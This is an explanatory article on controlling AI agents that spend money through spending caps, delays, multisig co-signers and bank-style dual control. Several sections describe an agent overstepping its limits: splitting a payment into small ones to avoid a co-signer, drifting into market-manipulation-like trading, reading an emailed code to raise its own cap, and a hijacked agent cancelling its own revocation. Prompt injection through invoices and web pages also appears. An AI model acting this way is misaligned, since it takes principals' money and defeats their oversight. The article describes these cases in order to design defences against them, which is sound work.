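# Spending limits, delays and second signatures as oversight for AI agents that handle money

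## How a tiered spending scheme works

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on its own. Some agents now spend money on data, computing time and software, and pay suppliers. The person or organisation whose money the agent spends is its principal. Approving every purchase saves the principal little work, but a principal who gives the agent full control of an account can lose everything in it. A tiered scheme therefore requires more checks for larger payments. The agent can make payments up to a set limit alone. Any payment above the limit is either delayed or needs approval from a co-signer, who can be a second person or another system.

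### What the agent holds

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, counts a system as an autonomous financial agent if it keeps assets or payment credentials over time, plans and carries out transactions without human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as payment networks. What it keeps may be a card, a bank login or a cryptographic key. A company can decline a payment made with a card or bank login, but a key on its own has no such company behind it. Mastercard, for example, now offers card credentials for agents, with constraints on what the agent may do, according to another *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026).

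A private key is a long secret number, and software derives a matching public key from it. The holder of the private key can sign a message such as "pay $60 to this address", and anyone can then check that the signature is genuine without learning the secret. A blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly, moves money when the signature is valid, with no other check on who sent the message. On Ethereum, one of the most widely used blockchains, anyone who has the private key to an ordinary account therefore controls it, as the network's own guide, *Ethereum accounts*, explains. That includes an AI agent that holds the key and a thief who copies it.

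The money on such a ledger is often a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) defines a payment stablecoin partly by the issuer's duty to redeem it for a fixed amount of money, and requires approved issuers to back their stablecoins at least one to one with reserves.

A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it only according to the rules in its code. *Introduction to smart contracts*, another Ethereum guide, compares it to a vending machine, which gives the promised output for the right input without a shop assistant. The rules can require several signatures (a multisig) or a fixed wait after someone announces a payment (a timelock). A contract can't access data outside the blockchain by itself. It can check an amount against a limit, but it can't check whether the goods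 arrived unless another service supplies that information.

Much of the current activity runs over x402, a protocol that lets software pay for individual web requests. Cloudflare's *x402* describes the steps. The agent's software requests a resource, and the server responds with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", a price, the token it accepts and an address to pay. The software signs a payment and repeats the request. The server, or an intermediary called a facilitator, then checks the signature and settles the payment on the blockchain. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange where x402 began, has handed the protocol to a foundation that started work in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, according to the Linux Foundation (2026).

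Payments over x402 averaged about 24 cents in the seven months after its launch in May 2025. *A402* (2026) reports more than 100 million payments in that period, worth $24 million in total. Cards cannot serve that market because the fee would be larger than the average payment. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a standard US online card rate of 2.9% plus 30 cents.

### Which payments can be reversed

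Credit card payments are the easiest for a payer to reverse. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that US law lets a consumer dispute a credit card purchase that never arrived or did not match what the seller agreed to deliver. Instant bank transfers are harder to reverse. Dresner (2026), who writes on the payments industry, points out that these transfers, the US service Zelle and stablecoins all started as immediate and irrevocable, and that they encounter consumer law as they move into retail use. In the United States, that law entitles a consumer to reimbursement for an unauthorised transaction.

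An agent's mistaken payment may not count as unauthorised. Goodwin explains that a consumer who gives an agent payment credentials is presumed to have authorised what the agent does with them, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. A company paying its suppliers is not a consumer, so consumer protections would not cover it.

In x402's ordinary payment modes, a settled payment is final and there are no chargebacks, so, as Coinbase tells developers, buyers are responsible for choosing whom they pay. The seller can return the money as a new payment, but the protocol does not require it. MPP, a rival protocol, also leaves refunds of one-off charges to the seller, according to MPP's *Refunds*. The GENIUS Act recognises that courts and federal agencies can order a stablecoin issuer to freeze or seize coins, but such orders are a remedy for sizeable thefts and don't help with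 a wrong invoice. A check on these payments therefore helps only if it happens before the money is sent.

### A worked example

Suppose a company lets an agent pay its suppliers from a stablecoin account under the following rules. The company and the figures are invented.

| Payment | What must happen before the money leaves |
|---|---|
| Up to $100 | Nothing; the agent pays alone |
| Above $100 and up to $1,000 | The payment waits one hour, and the company can cancel it |
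| Above $1,000 | A co-signer approves it |
| Any payment that would take the day's total without a co-signer above $2,000 | A co-signer approves it |

The $2,000 is an aggregate cap on what the agent can send without a second signature in a day, however many payments it makes. "A day" here means any 24-hour period. If the count reset at midnight, the agent could send $2,000 just before midnight and another $2,000 just after.

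At ten in the morning the agent buys a $60 set of market data. The amount is under the limit and the day's total is still zero, so the payment goes out at once and settles about a second later. Nobody at the company reviews it. If the data turn out to be worthless, the company loses the $60 unless the seller chooses to refund it.

Five minutes later the agent orders a $600 repair. The payment enters a queue and the company gets a notice. Anyone with the right to cancel the payment can do so until 11:05; otherwise it goes through. It counts towards the aggregate cap as soon as it enters the queue, because otherwise the agent could queue a dozen such payments before the first went out. The running total is now $660, which leaves $1,340 under the cap.

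The agent then receives a $6,000 invoice for equipment. It can prepare this payment but cannot send it. A co-signer sees the payee, the amount and the stated reason, and approves or declines. The $6,000 does not count towards the cap, which covers only money sent without a second signature. If nobody responds, the $600 payment still goes through but the $6,000 payment does not.

A payment that would only have to wait because of its amount can still need a co-signer if it takes the day's total over the $2,000 cap. If the agent had already spent $1,700 that day, the $600 repair would bring the total to $2,300 and would go to the co-signer. The cap is also the scheme's main defense against splitting, where an agent breaks one payment into several smaller ones so that each stays under the limit. The agent can send twenty $100 payments within a minute, but the next one needs a co-signer. The company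 can therefore lose $2,000 a day without a second signature, or $14,000 in a week if nobody checks the account.

Commercial products have most of these parts. Fireblocks, a firm that safeguards cryptographic keys for businesses, offers a cap on each payment, an hourly or daily cap on the total, an allowlist (a list of the only payees the agent may pay) and a human approver above a set amount, who gets the request on a phone. Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls* also advises companies to keep little money in the agent's account and top it up on a schedule, because the agent can't spend more than the balance, whatever the rules permit. It suggests capping each x402 payment at one dollar or less, far below the $100 in the example. The lower cap makes sense because, at 24 cents a payment, an agent could make more than 8,000 purchases before reaching $2,000 without ever triggering a $100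 limit.

### Five kinds of failure

Payments go wrong for different reasons, and a rule that catches one kind of failure can be useless against another.

An agent can misspend money without anyone attacking it. Mao and colleagues note that an agent may reason correctly about a purchase and still produce the wrong instruction, for instance through a unit conversion. Stablecoin software makes such mistakes easy because it counts in very small units. A one-cent cap in Coinbase's sample code appears as 10,000 units of USDC, the dollar stablecoin that most x402 payments use. Retries can also cause errors, and Coinbase warns that the buyer can pay twice if the agent creates a new payment while one is still pending. The worked scheme would catch a $60 bill that the agent misread as $6,000, but not a $60 bill paid twice.

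An agent can also act on text that somebody planted for it. Agents read web pages, invoices and messages, and a language model has no reliable way to tell information from instructions in what it reads. Security researchers call hiding commands in such text prompt injection. Mao and colleagues list news articles, token names and messages from other agents among the places where commands can be hidden. In the simplest version, the attacker asks for money. *Hardening x402* (2026) includes among its threats a wallet that drains because the agent has no spending limit and pays what the server demands. The size of an honest error has nothing to do with the spending rules, but an attacker who knows or guesses that the limit is $100 will ask for $95.

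A dishonest seller can cheat an agent without deceiving its software. The agent buys what its principal wanted at the quoted price, and the seller delivers nothing or something worthless. x402 requires payment before delivery, and its facilitators settle payments without checking that the seller did the work. *A402* aims to fix this weakness. The signature protects the amount and the recipient from tampering but doesn't guarantee the quality of the goods. Coinbase runs a catalogue of x402 services in which a successful payment triggers a listing, and it tells buyers not to treat a listing as an endorsement. An amount limit caps the loss from each such purchase, but preventing the loss requires some knowledge of the seller.

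A thief who steals the agent's key can sign payments directly, however careful or well instructed the agent is. The theft may still start with the agent, since Mao and colleagues warn that prompt injection can lead an agent to reveal its credentials. If the key gives complete control of the account, the thief can take the whole balance, but if the account itself applies the worked scheme to every signature from that key, the thief can take only $2,000 a day until somebody revokes the key. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, argues on these grounds that agents should never have the usual kind of key, which gives its holder sole control, and should instead get delegated authority with caps, time limits and a means of revocation.

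The remaining failure occurs when an agent breaks a rule to finish its task. Say the company has told the agent to settle a supplier's $1,200 invoice today, but the co-signer is on a plane. The agent could settle it with twelve payments of $100, each valid on its own. Zhang and colleagues call the general problem "misuse under valid authorization". The closest evidence in Mao and colleagues comes from trading. They cite work suggesting that agents told to maximise profit can drift into conduct resembling market manipulation without anyone asking for it. Unlike honest error and theft, this failure involves a system that has access to the company's own accounts, information about the rule and a reason to get round it.

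### Rules outside the agent and instructions to it

A principal can write "never pay more than $100 without asking" into the agent's instructions. The model reads this as text, along with the supplier's web page, the invoice and everything else it is given. A capable model will usually comply, but the instruction relies on the model's own judgement, which fails when the agent misreads a figure, follows a planted command or decides that the task matters more. The instruction also can't stop a thief who has the key, because the thief can spend the money without going through the model.

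Software outside the agent enforces the spending limit. The agent submits a payment request, and the software compares the amount with the limit. If the request fails this check, no valid signature is produced. An attacker who persuades the model to send $6,000 therefore gets only a request for $6,000, which goes to the co-signer like any other request of that size.

The ability of a spending rule to withstand tampering depends partly on how far outside the agent it is enforced. Coinbase supplies caps on single payments and on rolling totals that run in the paying program itself. Such a cap is ordinary code, so misleading text on a web page does not affect it, but anyone who takes over the program can remove it, and so could an agent with permission to edit its own software. A rule enforced by the service that holds the key is harder to remove. Under the Fireblocks arrangement, the agent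 never has the key and must request each signature, and its own software contains no spending cap. According to Fireblocks, the caps therefore hold even if an attacker controls the machine on which the agent runs. The rule can also be written into a smart contract. *AgentBank* (Xiang, Perešíni and colleagues, 2026) proposes a contract from which agents spend under limits on the blockchain and under mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy and on what terms.

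A tiered scheme doesn't help if the agent can change its rules. Fireblocks recommends requiring two approvers for any change to a spending policy. This applies dual control, the banking rule that no one person can complete a sensitive transaction alone. Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, tells developers to keep the wallet's rules independent of any instructions that a paid service sends back.

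These limits are firm but narrow. Software outside the agent can check an amount, a payee, a time and a running total, but it cannot easily tell whether the company needed the repair or whether a forged email prompted the order. Gong would therefore put hard constraints, such as caps and approved payees, as close to the wallet as possible, and leave questions of judgement, such as whether a permitted payee is an appropriate one, to systems that can interpret the mandate and call in a human. Instructions to the agent are still useful, because an agent that understands the budget will make fewer requests that have to be refused.

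People disagree about how to control large payments by an agent. Some would require a human co-signer, because a person who knows the business can refuse a payment that satisfies every written rule. Others would delay large payments, so that the principal can cancel a bad one without having to approve all the good ones. Advocates of policy engines, software outside the agent that checks each proposed payment against fixed rules, would have the engine provide the second signature, because it responds immediately and isn't subject to fatigue. Still others think the principal should restrict whom the agent pays and for what, instead of the amount.

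## The case for a human co-signer above a limit

Banks have long required two people to send a wire transfer, and the makers of shared cryptocurrency accounts have built a similar rule into software. Under such a rule, an agent can prepare any payment, but a person must approve those above the limit. Some in the payments industry think companies already have most of the controls they need. PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026) reports that Ryan Taylor, of the payments company WEX, thinks programmable controls like those on virtual cards could solve one of the hardest problems with agents. A virtual card is a card number that a company can issue for a single purchase or supplier.

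### How banks split a payment between two people

Banks call this two-person rule dual control. Baker Boyer, a US bank, explains to business customers that it differs from separation of duties, the wider idea that no one person should have access to every critical function.

The usual form of dual control is maker-checker, in which one employee (the maker) enters a payment and another (the checker) releases it. *Funds Transfer Operations (Wire Room)*, a chapter of the US bank supervisors' handbook on information technology, describes the steps. A customer asks for a transfer in person, by phone, by fax or online. The bank verifies the request, for example with a code word or by calling the customer back. An operator types the payment order into a terminal and it goes to a second terminal, where another employee checks that it is accurate and properly authorised. The bank sends the order to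 the Federal Reserve, which runs the Fedwire network, only after this check. Each message has a sequence number, so a missing record leaves a gap in the sequence.

Wires have this much protection because nobody can take them back. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation insures US bank deposits and examines many banks. Its guide for examiners, *Wire Transfers* (2025), describes Fedwire settlement as immediate, final and irrevocable, for any amount up to $999,999,999.99. Stablecoin payments are similarly final, and the checker is the last person who can stop either kind of payment.

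Under the FDIC guide, examiners also check whether different people set up access to the wire system, enter payments and approve them. Nobody who can send wires should have more than one set of credentials. That rule matters for agents because if an employee writes the agent's instructions and also approves its payments, every large payment has two signatures but only one person has decided on it. Dual control therefore requires a co-signer who does not direct the agent.

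Small banks often lack the staff for a complete separation of duties. The handbook suggests they rotate duties and review payments internally instead. *Payment Systems* (2021), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, includes a questionnaire for examiners. One question is whether employees must take two weeks off, which gives colleagues a chance to discover anything an absent employee was hiding.

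Tiered schemes for agents are looser than this practice. In the handbook's procedure, a second employee checks each outgoing wire, whatever the amount. A tiered scheme lets an agent both make and check payments below its limit. The justification is that paying a person to check a 24-cent payment would cost more than the payment itself.

### Who may approve how much

A table of authority lists the largest payment that each person or position may approve. FDIC examiners look for dollar limits on the staff who enter or approve wires, and check that those limits match the bank's policies or what its board approved. The National Credit Union Administration's *Wire Transfer Review Procedures*, written for its examiners, covers the official authorisation list and each user's limit. Companies that bank with these institutions name their own approvers, and FDIC examiners check that the bank keeps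 a current record of each customer's authorised signers.

The company in the worked example could add an agent to such a table as its most junior member. The figures are again invented.

| Payment | Who may release it |
|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | The agent, subject to the one-hour delay above $100 and the daily cap |
| Above $1,000 and up to $10,000 | The office manager |
| Above $10,000 and up to $100,000 | The treasurer |
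| Above $100,000 | The treasurer and a director together |

A $6,000 equipment invoice would go to the office manager. If the agent misread it as $60,000, the request would go to the treasurer, who sees fewer requests and has more reason to question a surprising one.

The table has to stay current. The FDIC guide tells examiners to check that no former employee still appears on the list of wire users. For a cryptocurrency account, this means removing a departing signer's key, which otherwise keeps working.

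### Accounts that need several keys

A multisig builds dual control into the account. Its smart contract stores a list of *n* keys and a threshold, *m*, which is the number of those keys that must sign before money can leave. An account with three keys and a threshold of two is called a 2-of-3.

Software computes a hash from the payee, the amount and any further instructions. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of those details change. Each signer signs the same hash with their own key. Before paying, the contract computes the hash again and checks that at least *m* of the listed keys have signed it. An agent therefore can't collect approvals for a $600 payment and use them to send $6,000. The hash also covers a serial number, so nobody can use the same approvals twice.

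Safe, which makes a widely used multisig, describes a set-up for agents in *Human approval for AI agent actions*. The agent prepares a payment, signs its hash and sends both to an online service. The payment appears in a queue in the human signers' wallet software. Each person can add a signature, and once there are enough, one of them can execute the payment. The signers depend on their screens to show the payment details accurately, and the screens were inaccurate when thieves robbed the exchange Bybit in 2025.

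Safe recommends a 2-of-3, 3-of-5 or 5-of-7 account with the agent as one signer. Each setup requires at least two signatures, so the agent can't pay alone. Each also has at least one spare key, so the account still works if somebody loses one.

In a 2-of-3 account whose signers are the agent, the treasurer and the office manager, any two of them can make a payment. An attacker who takes over the agent has only one signature and cannot move any money. The treasurer and the office manager can then replace the agent's key without its cooperation. If the treasurer loses their key, the office manager and the agent can still make payments and can register a new key for the treasurer.

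If both things happen at once, the office manager has only one working signature out of the two required. The attacker still can't take the money, but the company can't get it out either, and the attacker could demand a ransom for the missing signature.

A 3-of-5 account with the agent and four people avoids this deadlock. If one person loses a key while an attacker controls the agent, the other three people still have enough signatures to move the money or replace both keys.

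The 3-of-5 account also protects better against a bad approval than the 2-of-3. An attacker who controls the agent can add its signature to anything, so an *m*-of-*n* account effectively becomes an (*m* − 1)-of-(*n* − 1) account among the people. One careless or dishonest person is then enough to complete a theft from the 2-of-3 account, while the 3-of-5 requires two. A treasurer who insists that two people agree to every large payment should therefore not count the agent as one of them.

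| Account, with the agent as one signer | People who must sign with the agent | Keys it can lose and still pay | If one person loses a key while an attacker controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-3 | 1 of 2 | 1 | The money is stuck |
| 3-of-5 | 2 of 4 | 2 | The other three people can move it |
| 5-of-7 | 4 of 6 | 2 | The other five people can move it |

In the sample code in Safe's guide, the agent creates the account and enters the addresses of the two human signers. An attacker who controlled the agent at that point could have it enter the attacker's addresses instead. Somebody should compare the list with the real signers' addresses before putting money into the account. After that, the agent cannot change the list alone, because a change needs as many signatures as a payment.

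### Letting one key spend a little alone

Safe's set-up for agents requires a person to sign every payment, however small. To require a person only above a limit, the signers can add a spending allowance, which lets one key spend up to a set sum without the others. The allowance resets after a fixed period.

The signers approve the allowance once, with the usual number of signatures. A contract then records which key may spend, which token it may spend, the spending limit, how often the allowance resets and how much the key has spent since the last reset. When the agent requests a payment, the contract resets the amount spent to zero if the period has ended, then adds the new payment. If the total is within the allowance, the payment goes through with only the agent's signature.

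Say the allowance is $500 a week and the agent has spent $180 since Monday. A request for $340 would bring the total to $520, so the contract rejects it. The agent can still propose the payment to the human signers through the ordinary queue. The allowance returns to $500 at the next reset, and unspent money doesn't carry over.

An allowance of this kind caps the total but not the size of a single payment, so the agent could spend all $500 at once. A company that wants a person to see every payment above $100 has to add that rule.

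### What companies can use now

Fireblocks recommends that a company with many agents give each one its own account and credentials, so that a compromised agent can't touch another's money and the company can revoke that agent's access without stopping the rest. It compares this to corporate cards. Finance staff can use the blockchain and the payment intermediary's records to check what each agent spent, so they don't have to rely on the agent's own report.

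Circle, the company that issues USDC, offers caps on its agent wallets but describes no co-signer. A principal who customises the caps must set per-transaction, daily, weekly and monthly limits. By default, the wallet can move up to 100 USDC a month. Circle rejects any request over a limit, so to make the payment, a person must raise the limit or pay another way. Raising the limit is cruder than adding a second signature, because it also makes room for payments that nobody has reviewed.

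Circle confirms each change to the limits with a one-time code emailed to the address linked to the agent's session. The code is a useful check if only a person can read that mailbox. If the principal has also given the agent access to it, the agent could read the code and raise its own limit. Circle's caps can also be bypassed, because an account on a blockchain can give another address permission to withdraw tokens later. Circle counts new permissions against the caps at their full amount, but it does not revoke old ones, and whoever has an old permission can use it without passing through Circle's checks.

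Shops are beginning to offer consumers a simpler version. On 21 October 2026, Walmart announced Agent Profiles, which give each AI agent its own profile inside a customer's account, and said they would launch within a month (*Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers*, 2026). An agent that shops at Walmart today signs in as the customer, and its purchases appear in the order history alongside the customer's own (Rijo, *Walmart lets AI agents buy within customer-set limits*, 2026). A profile separates the agent's purchases from the customer's. The customer can require approval for every purchase or let the agent buy within a limit (Walmart's examples are $50, $100 and $200).

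Walmart has not specified whether the limit applies per order, per day or per month, according to Rijo. A $100 limit per order would let an agent spend $1,000 in a day across ten orders, while a $100 monthly limit would stop it at $100 for the month. Walmart likens a profile to an authorised user on a credit card, according to The Straits Times' *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers* (2026). On the same day, the AI company Anthropic released a preview of Claude Duet, an agent that can make online purchases with the user's approval.

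### A bounded loss and a named person

The best argument for a human co-signer is that it limits the damage even if nobody knows what the agent is trying to do. An agent that requests $6,000 needs a second signature, and the company can refuse without first working out whether the request came from an error, a planted instruction or a determination to finish the task.

The principal can calculate the most money that can leave the account without a person's approval. If the agent can spend *A* in each period and the account holds *B*, the loss over *k* periods cannot exceed the smaller of *k* × *A* and *B*. With $3,000 in the account and an allowance of $500 a week, an agent that nobody checks for four weeks can lose up to $2,000, and never more than $3,000 unless somebody adds money. The calculation only works if the cap applies to total spending in each period, since an agent could get round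 a limit on single payments by splitting them. A known maximum also helps with insurance. FDIC examiners consider whether a bank's insurance cover is adequate for its transaction limits.

The guarantee is weaker for payments above the limit, because it depends on whether the co-signer refuses a bad request. But the co-signer has ways to check a request that the software lacks. The office manager may know that the company ordered no equipment, or can phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

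A co-signer also gives the company someone who is accountable for the payment. In its questionnaire, the OCC asks for documentary evidence that supervisors signed off on each day's activity. An auditor can ask the office manager why the $6,000 went out, and the company can discipline or retrain a manager who approved it carelessly. The prospect of either would not deter an agent. People who know they will have to explain a payment have a reason to read it before they approve it.

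A multisig records only which keys signed, so the company has to keep its own list of who holds each key. Holding a co-signer accountable is also fair only if they have time to review the requests. If a company sends one manager hundreds of requests a day, it can blame that manager when something goes wrong, but the manager can do little checking.

### The cost of waiting

The main objection to a human co-signer is the delay. An agent can find a supplier, compare prices and prepare an order in seconds, but then has to wait for a person to approve it. Safe acknowledges that collecting the signatures can take minutes or hours and that this makes the account less agile.

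Supporters reply that only large payments wait. This reply is very strong for the small purchases that agents make over x402. The protocol handled more than 100 million payments in its first seven months, worth $24 million in total. At most 240,000 of them could have been for $100 or more, so requiring a co-signer from $100 upwards would have affected fewer than one in 400. A company whose agent pays suppliers' invoices would send a much larger share to a person, but most invoices allow days for payment, so an hour's wait does little harm.

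The wait for approval depends partly on how many people can sign and how many must. Suppose the agent has already signed, and each human signer independently has an even chance of responding within an hour. A 2-of-3 account needs one of two people, and the chance of getting that signature within the hour is 75%. A 3-of-5 account needs two of four people, which gives 69%, and a 5-of-7 needs four of six, which gives 34%. The 3-of-5 is almost as quick as the 2-of-3 and much safer, while the 5-of-7 mainly suits sums worth a long wait. Real signers are less independent than this, because colleagues in one office tend to be asleep at the same time, while an agent works through the night.

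The reply fails for payments that are both large and urgent. A price may be available to a trading agent for only a few seconds, and a borrower may have to add collateral quickly when a market falls. A late signature can then cost as much as a bad payment. A company can prepare for some of these payments by approving a payee and a maximum amount in advance, much as banks keep templates for recurring wires. It can't do that for an urgent payment to somebody it has never dealt with, and fraudulent requests often look like this.

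## The case for delaying large payments

A delayed payment goes out automatically unless someone with the right to cancel it does so in time, whereas a payment that needs a second signature can't go out until the co-signer acts, even if nothing is wrong with it. Hacking Distributed's *How to Implement Secure Bitcoin Vaults* (2016) compares one such delay to reporting a stolen card to the bank, which voids the thief's transactions. It adds that thieves have less reason to steal a key if they expect the owner to cancel the transactions they make with it.

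### How a timelock works

Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, added a timelock in 2019. Until then, its administrators could change its rules instantly. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2019), which audited the new code, explained that the timelock would make every change public at least two days in advance, so customers who disliked a change could withdraw their money first. The timelock can also delay a payment, because it accepts any instruction that a blockchain account can carry out.

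*timelock* (ryanmmmmm, 2021) is a lightly modified copy of the code. To queue an instruction, the administrator submits its details and the earliest time at which it may run. The contract rejects any time before the end of the delay, which can be 2 to 30 days. It then computes a hash of the details, including the recipient, the amount and the time, and marks that hash as queued. Cancelling removes the mark. To execute the instruction, the administrator submits the details again, and the contract runs it only if the hash is still marked and the time has come. An instruction expires 14 days after its earliest time, so a forgotten payment can't go out months later.

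In this code, a single administrator queues, cancels and executes transactions. For the lending service, the administrator is another contract, which counts the votes of Compound's token holders. According to Compound, anyone can trigger a proposal once it has won a vote and waited two days, and its proposer can cancel it until someone does. A company that made its agent the administrator would gain little, because nobody else could cancel the agent's payments.

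TimelockController, a timelock that OpenZeppelin publishes for other developers, divides these powers among four roles. According to OpenZeppelin's *Governance*, proposers schedule payments, cancellers stop them, executors trigger them after the delay, and an admin assigns the roles. In the worked example, the agent would be a proposer and the office manager would be a canceller. The company could let anyone be an executor, since executors can only trigger scheduled payments whose delay has passed.

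The default settings are risky for this purpose. Every proposer also becomes a canceller when the contract is set up, and OpenZeppelin warns that a proposer could cancel the operation that would remove it. A hijacked agent could do this each time the company tried to revoke its role. The company should therefore remove the agent's right to cancel before putting money into the account. Maple Finance's *GovernorTimelock* avoids the problem because its code lets cancellers stop proposals but not role changes.

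TimelockController also has no expiry, so a payment that has finished its wait stays ready until somebody executes or cancels it. OpenZeppelin's *Timelock API Reference* describes a newer version that adds a grace period.

### Vaults and recovery keys

*Bitcoin Covenants*, by Möser, Eyal and Sirer, proposes a Bitcoin vault that delays withdrawals. The vault has an everyday key and a recovery key, which the owner preferably keeps on a device with no internet connection. The everyday key can only announce a withdrawal. The announcement appears on the public ledger, and the coins stay locked for a set period. The paper's example is 100 blocks, or about 17 hours at Bitcoin's usual pace.

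An owner who sees a withdrawal they didn't make can immediately use the recovery key to redirect the coins to a different address. The owner can spend them after a new 100-block wait. An agent could hold the everyday key while its principal holds the recovery key.

The design still gives some protection if a thief steals both keys. The thief can redirect the coins, but so can the owner, and each redirection restarts the delay. As long as the owner keeps responding, neither can withdraw the coins, so the thief might offer to stop in return for a share. Möser and colleagues point out that the thief would have to contact the victim to make this offer, which would give investigators a lead. In an ordinary multisig, a thief with enough keys can take everything immediately.

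The paper introduced a new instruction for Bitcoin's software because Bitcoin couldn't enforce these rules at the time. Other researchers have since proposed alternatives, and the MIT Digital Currency Initiative's *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults* examines several of them. According to Bitcoin Optech, some vaults need no change to Bitcoin because their owners sign the permitted transactions in advance and then destroy the means of signing any others. In every version, the owner has to notice the theft attempt.

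### Adding a delay to a shared account

The Delay module, an add-on from the developer group Gnosis Guild, can delay payments from Safe's multisig accounts. It sits between the account and any party, such as an AI agent, that may spend from it without the signers' approval. The agent sends its payment to the module, which queues it. After a cooldown, anyone can execute the payment, unless it has passed an optional expiry time. Payments go out in the order they arrived.

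The module's owner, which can be the shared account itself, cancels a payment by moving the queue past it. According to the code on Gnosisscan, a site that displays blockchain records, this also skips every payment ahead of it. If the $600 repair is third in line, cancelling it before the first two have gone out cancels all three, and the agent has to queue the other two again. A payment that fails, perhaps because the account is short of money, blocks those behind it until it expires or the owner skips it.

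| | Compound's Timelock | OpenZeppelin's TimelockController | Delay module |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who queues | The administrator | Proposers | Any address the owner has enabled |
| Who cancels | The administrator | Cancellers, who include the proposers by default | The owner |
| Who executes | The administrator | Executors, or anyone | Anyone |
| When a payment expires | 14 days after it becomes ready | Never | Optional |
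| How the delay changes | Through the timelock, after the existing delay | Through the timelock, after the existing delay | The owner changes it at once |

The Delay module doesn't cover payments that the signers approve themselves. A company whose agent is one of the signers may want to delay those too, in case the human signers misunderstood what they approved. Cuesta Cañada (2026), in *Timelock Guard*, describes an add-on for this purpose from Optimism, which runs a blockchain linked to Ethereum. The signers collect the usual signatures and then schedule the payment, and the account can't execute it until the delay has passed. Cuesta Cañada thinks a timelock could probably have prevented the Bybit theft.

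Any one signer can cancel a payment, because it may be hard to assemble a group in an emergency. Each further cancellation in a row needs one more signature, up to a maximum, so that one stolen key can't block the account forever. The requirement returns to one signature after a successful payment. A hijacked agent in a 2-of-3 account could cancel the company's first attempt to remove the agent's key, but it would need a person's signature to cancel the second.

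*Safer Safes*, the specification for Optimism's add-on, warns that the add-on doesn't delay payments made through modules. Safe's spending allowances are modules, so an agent with an allowance could spend it without waiting.

### Enough time to object

A delay works only if somebody can notice the payment, decide that it is bad and cancel it before the delay ends.

In the worked example, the agent queues the $600 repair payment at 10:05, and it will go out at 11:05. Suppose the office manager sees the notice at 10:20 and phones the building's caretaker, who confirms at 10:35 that nothing needs repairing. The manager cancels the payment at 10:37, with 28 minutes to spare.

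If the agent queues the same payment at 2:05 a.m., the notice reaches a silenced phone, the money leaves at 3:05, and the manager sees the notice at eight. The company loses $600, as it would have without a delay. A thief with the agent's key could choose that hour to queue two payments of $1,000 and have both by about three. Only the aggregate cap would then prevent a larger loss.

A longer delay would help, but it would have to cover the longest time that nobody is watching, which is the 63 hours from six on Friday evening to nine on Monday morning. Few supplier invoices queued on an ordinary Tuesday should wait that long. A better rule would hold payments the agent queues outside office hours until, say, ten the next working morning, so that only those payments wait longer.

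Some products use much shorter delays. Gnosis Pay, which offers a payment card linked to a Safe account, uses the Delay module to hold transfers other than card payments for three minutes, partly so that a customer can't spend the same money twice. It also tells customers that the wait gives them a small window to stop a suspicious transfer. Three minutes is long enough for a computer to settle a card payment, but a customer who is away from their phone for that long would miss the window. In June 2026, an attacker used a flaw in the module to queue 41 transactions and then waited out the delay, according to CertiK's *GnosisPay Incident Analysis*.

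The window can also close abruptly. Gnosisscan's records for one copy of the module show that the five latest transactions all ran three minutes and five seconds after entering the queue, which suggests that software was executing them automatically.

Notices can fail as well. Cuesta Cañada reports that monitoring software often misses the signals timelocks send, and that attackers can fool it. Optimism's add-on therefore keeps a public list of every pending payment, with full details, that anyone can read at any time.

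Both the cancelling key and the alert have to be out of the agent's reach. If the only key that can cancel is on the agent's machine, an attacker who takes over that machine can prevent the company from cancelling a payment. If the agent sorts the office manager's email, it could delete the alert, and the hour's delay would pass without an objection. The alert should come from the account or from a separate service.

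Cancelling must also take effect immediately, because a response that has to wait needs a longer window. In Optimism's software, for example, a chosen fallback owner can take over an account if the signers appear to have lost their keys and don't respond within a set period. The signers' response has to pass through the timelock, so Optimism requires that period to be at least twice the timelock's delay.

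### What silence saves and what it costs

The main advantage of a delay is that good payments go through without anyone having to approve them, even when the office manager is on a plane. Someone still has to read the notices, and a manager who investigates every one does almost as much work as one who approves every payment. A delay saves work when the manager can skim the notices and investigate only the unusual ones.

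Whether that saving is worth the extra risk depends on the size of the payment. Let *p* be the share of payments that are bad and *L* the loss from each. Let *r* be the chance that a co-signer would refuse a bad payment, *q* the chance that somebody would cancel it during a delay, and *a* the extra labour cost of approving a payment instead of watching for it. Leaving aside the cost of waiting, a delay is cheaper when

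*a* > *p* × (*r* − *q*) × *L*.

Suppose one payment in 500 is bad, a co-signer would refuse 90% of bad payments, people watching during a delay would cancel 50%, and approval costs an extra dollar of somebody's time. On a $600 payment, approval would prevent an average of 48 cents more in losses than a delay, so the delay is cheaper. On a $6,000 payment it would prevent $4.80 more, so approval is cheaper. The two break even at $1,250. These figures are invented, but they show why a scheme might use delays for mid-sized payments and signatures for large ones. The share of bad payments won't stay fixed, however, because attackers who learn that nobody reads the notices will ask for amounts that are delayed but don't need a signature.

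The main drawback of a delay is that the payment goes through if nobody objects. If the $600 repair turns out to be a fraud, the payment record won't show whether the manager saw the notice and thought it was fine or was asleep. A signature at least shows who agreed. The company can recover some of that accountability by naming a person to watch the queue on each shift.

Delays also hold up urgent payments. In the worked scheme, the company could let a co-signer release the payment for an urgent repair early, while payments for ordinary repairs would go through after the delay without a signature. Another option is to exempt familiar transactions. A contributor to *Self-locked assets for individuals*, a discussion on Safe's forum, suggests delaying everything for about seven days except swaps between assets through approved contracts.

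Emergencies raise the same problem. OpenZeppelin pointed out in its audit that Compound's delay would prevent honest administrators from responding quickly to a serious bug. Compound therefore created a pause guardian, who can shut down certain functions immediately. At first the guardian could also switch them back on, but Compound removed that power after the audit. A company could similarly let the office manager freeze the agent's account at once, but require a second person to unfreeze it.

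### Delaying changes to the rules

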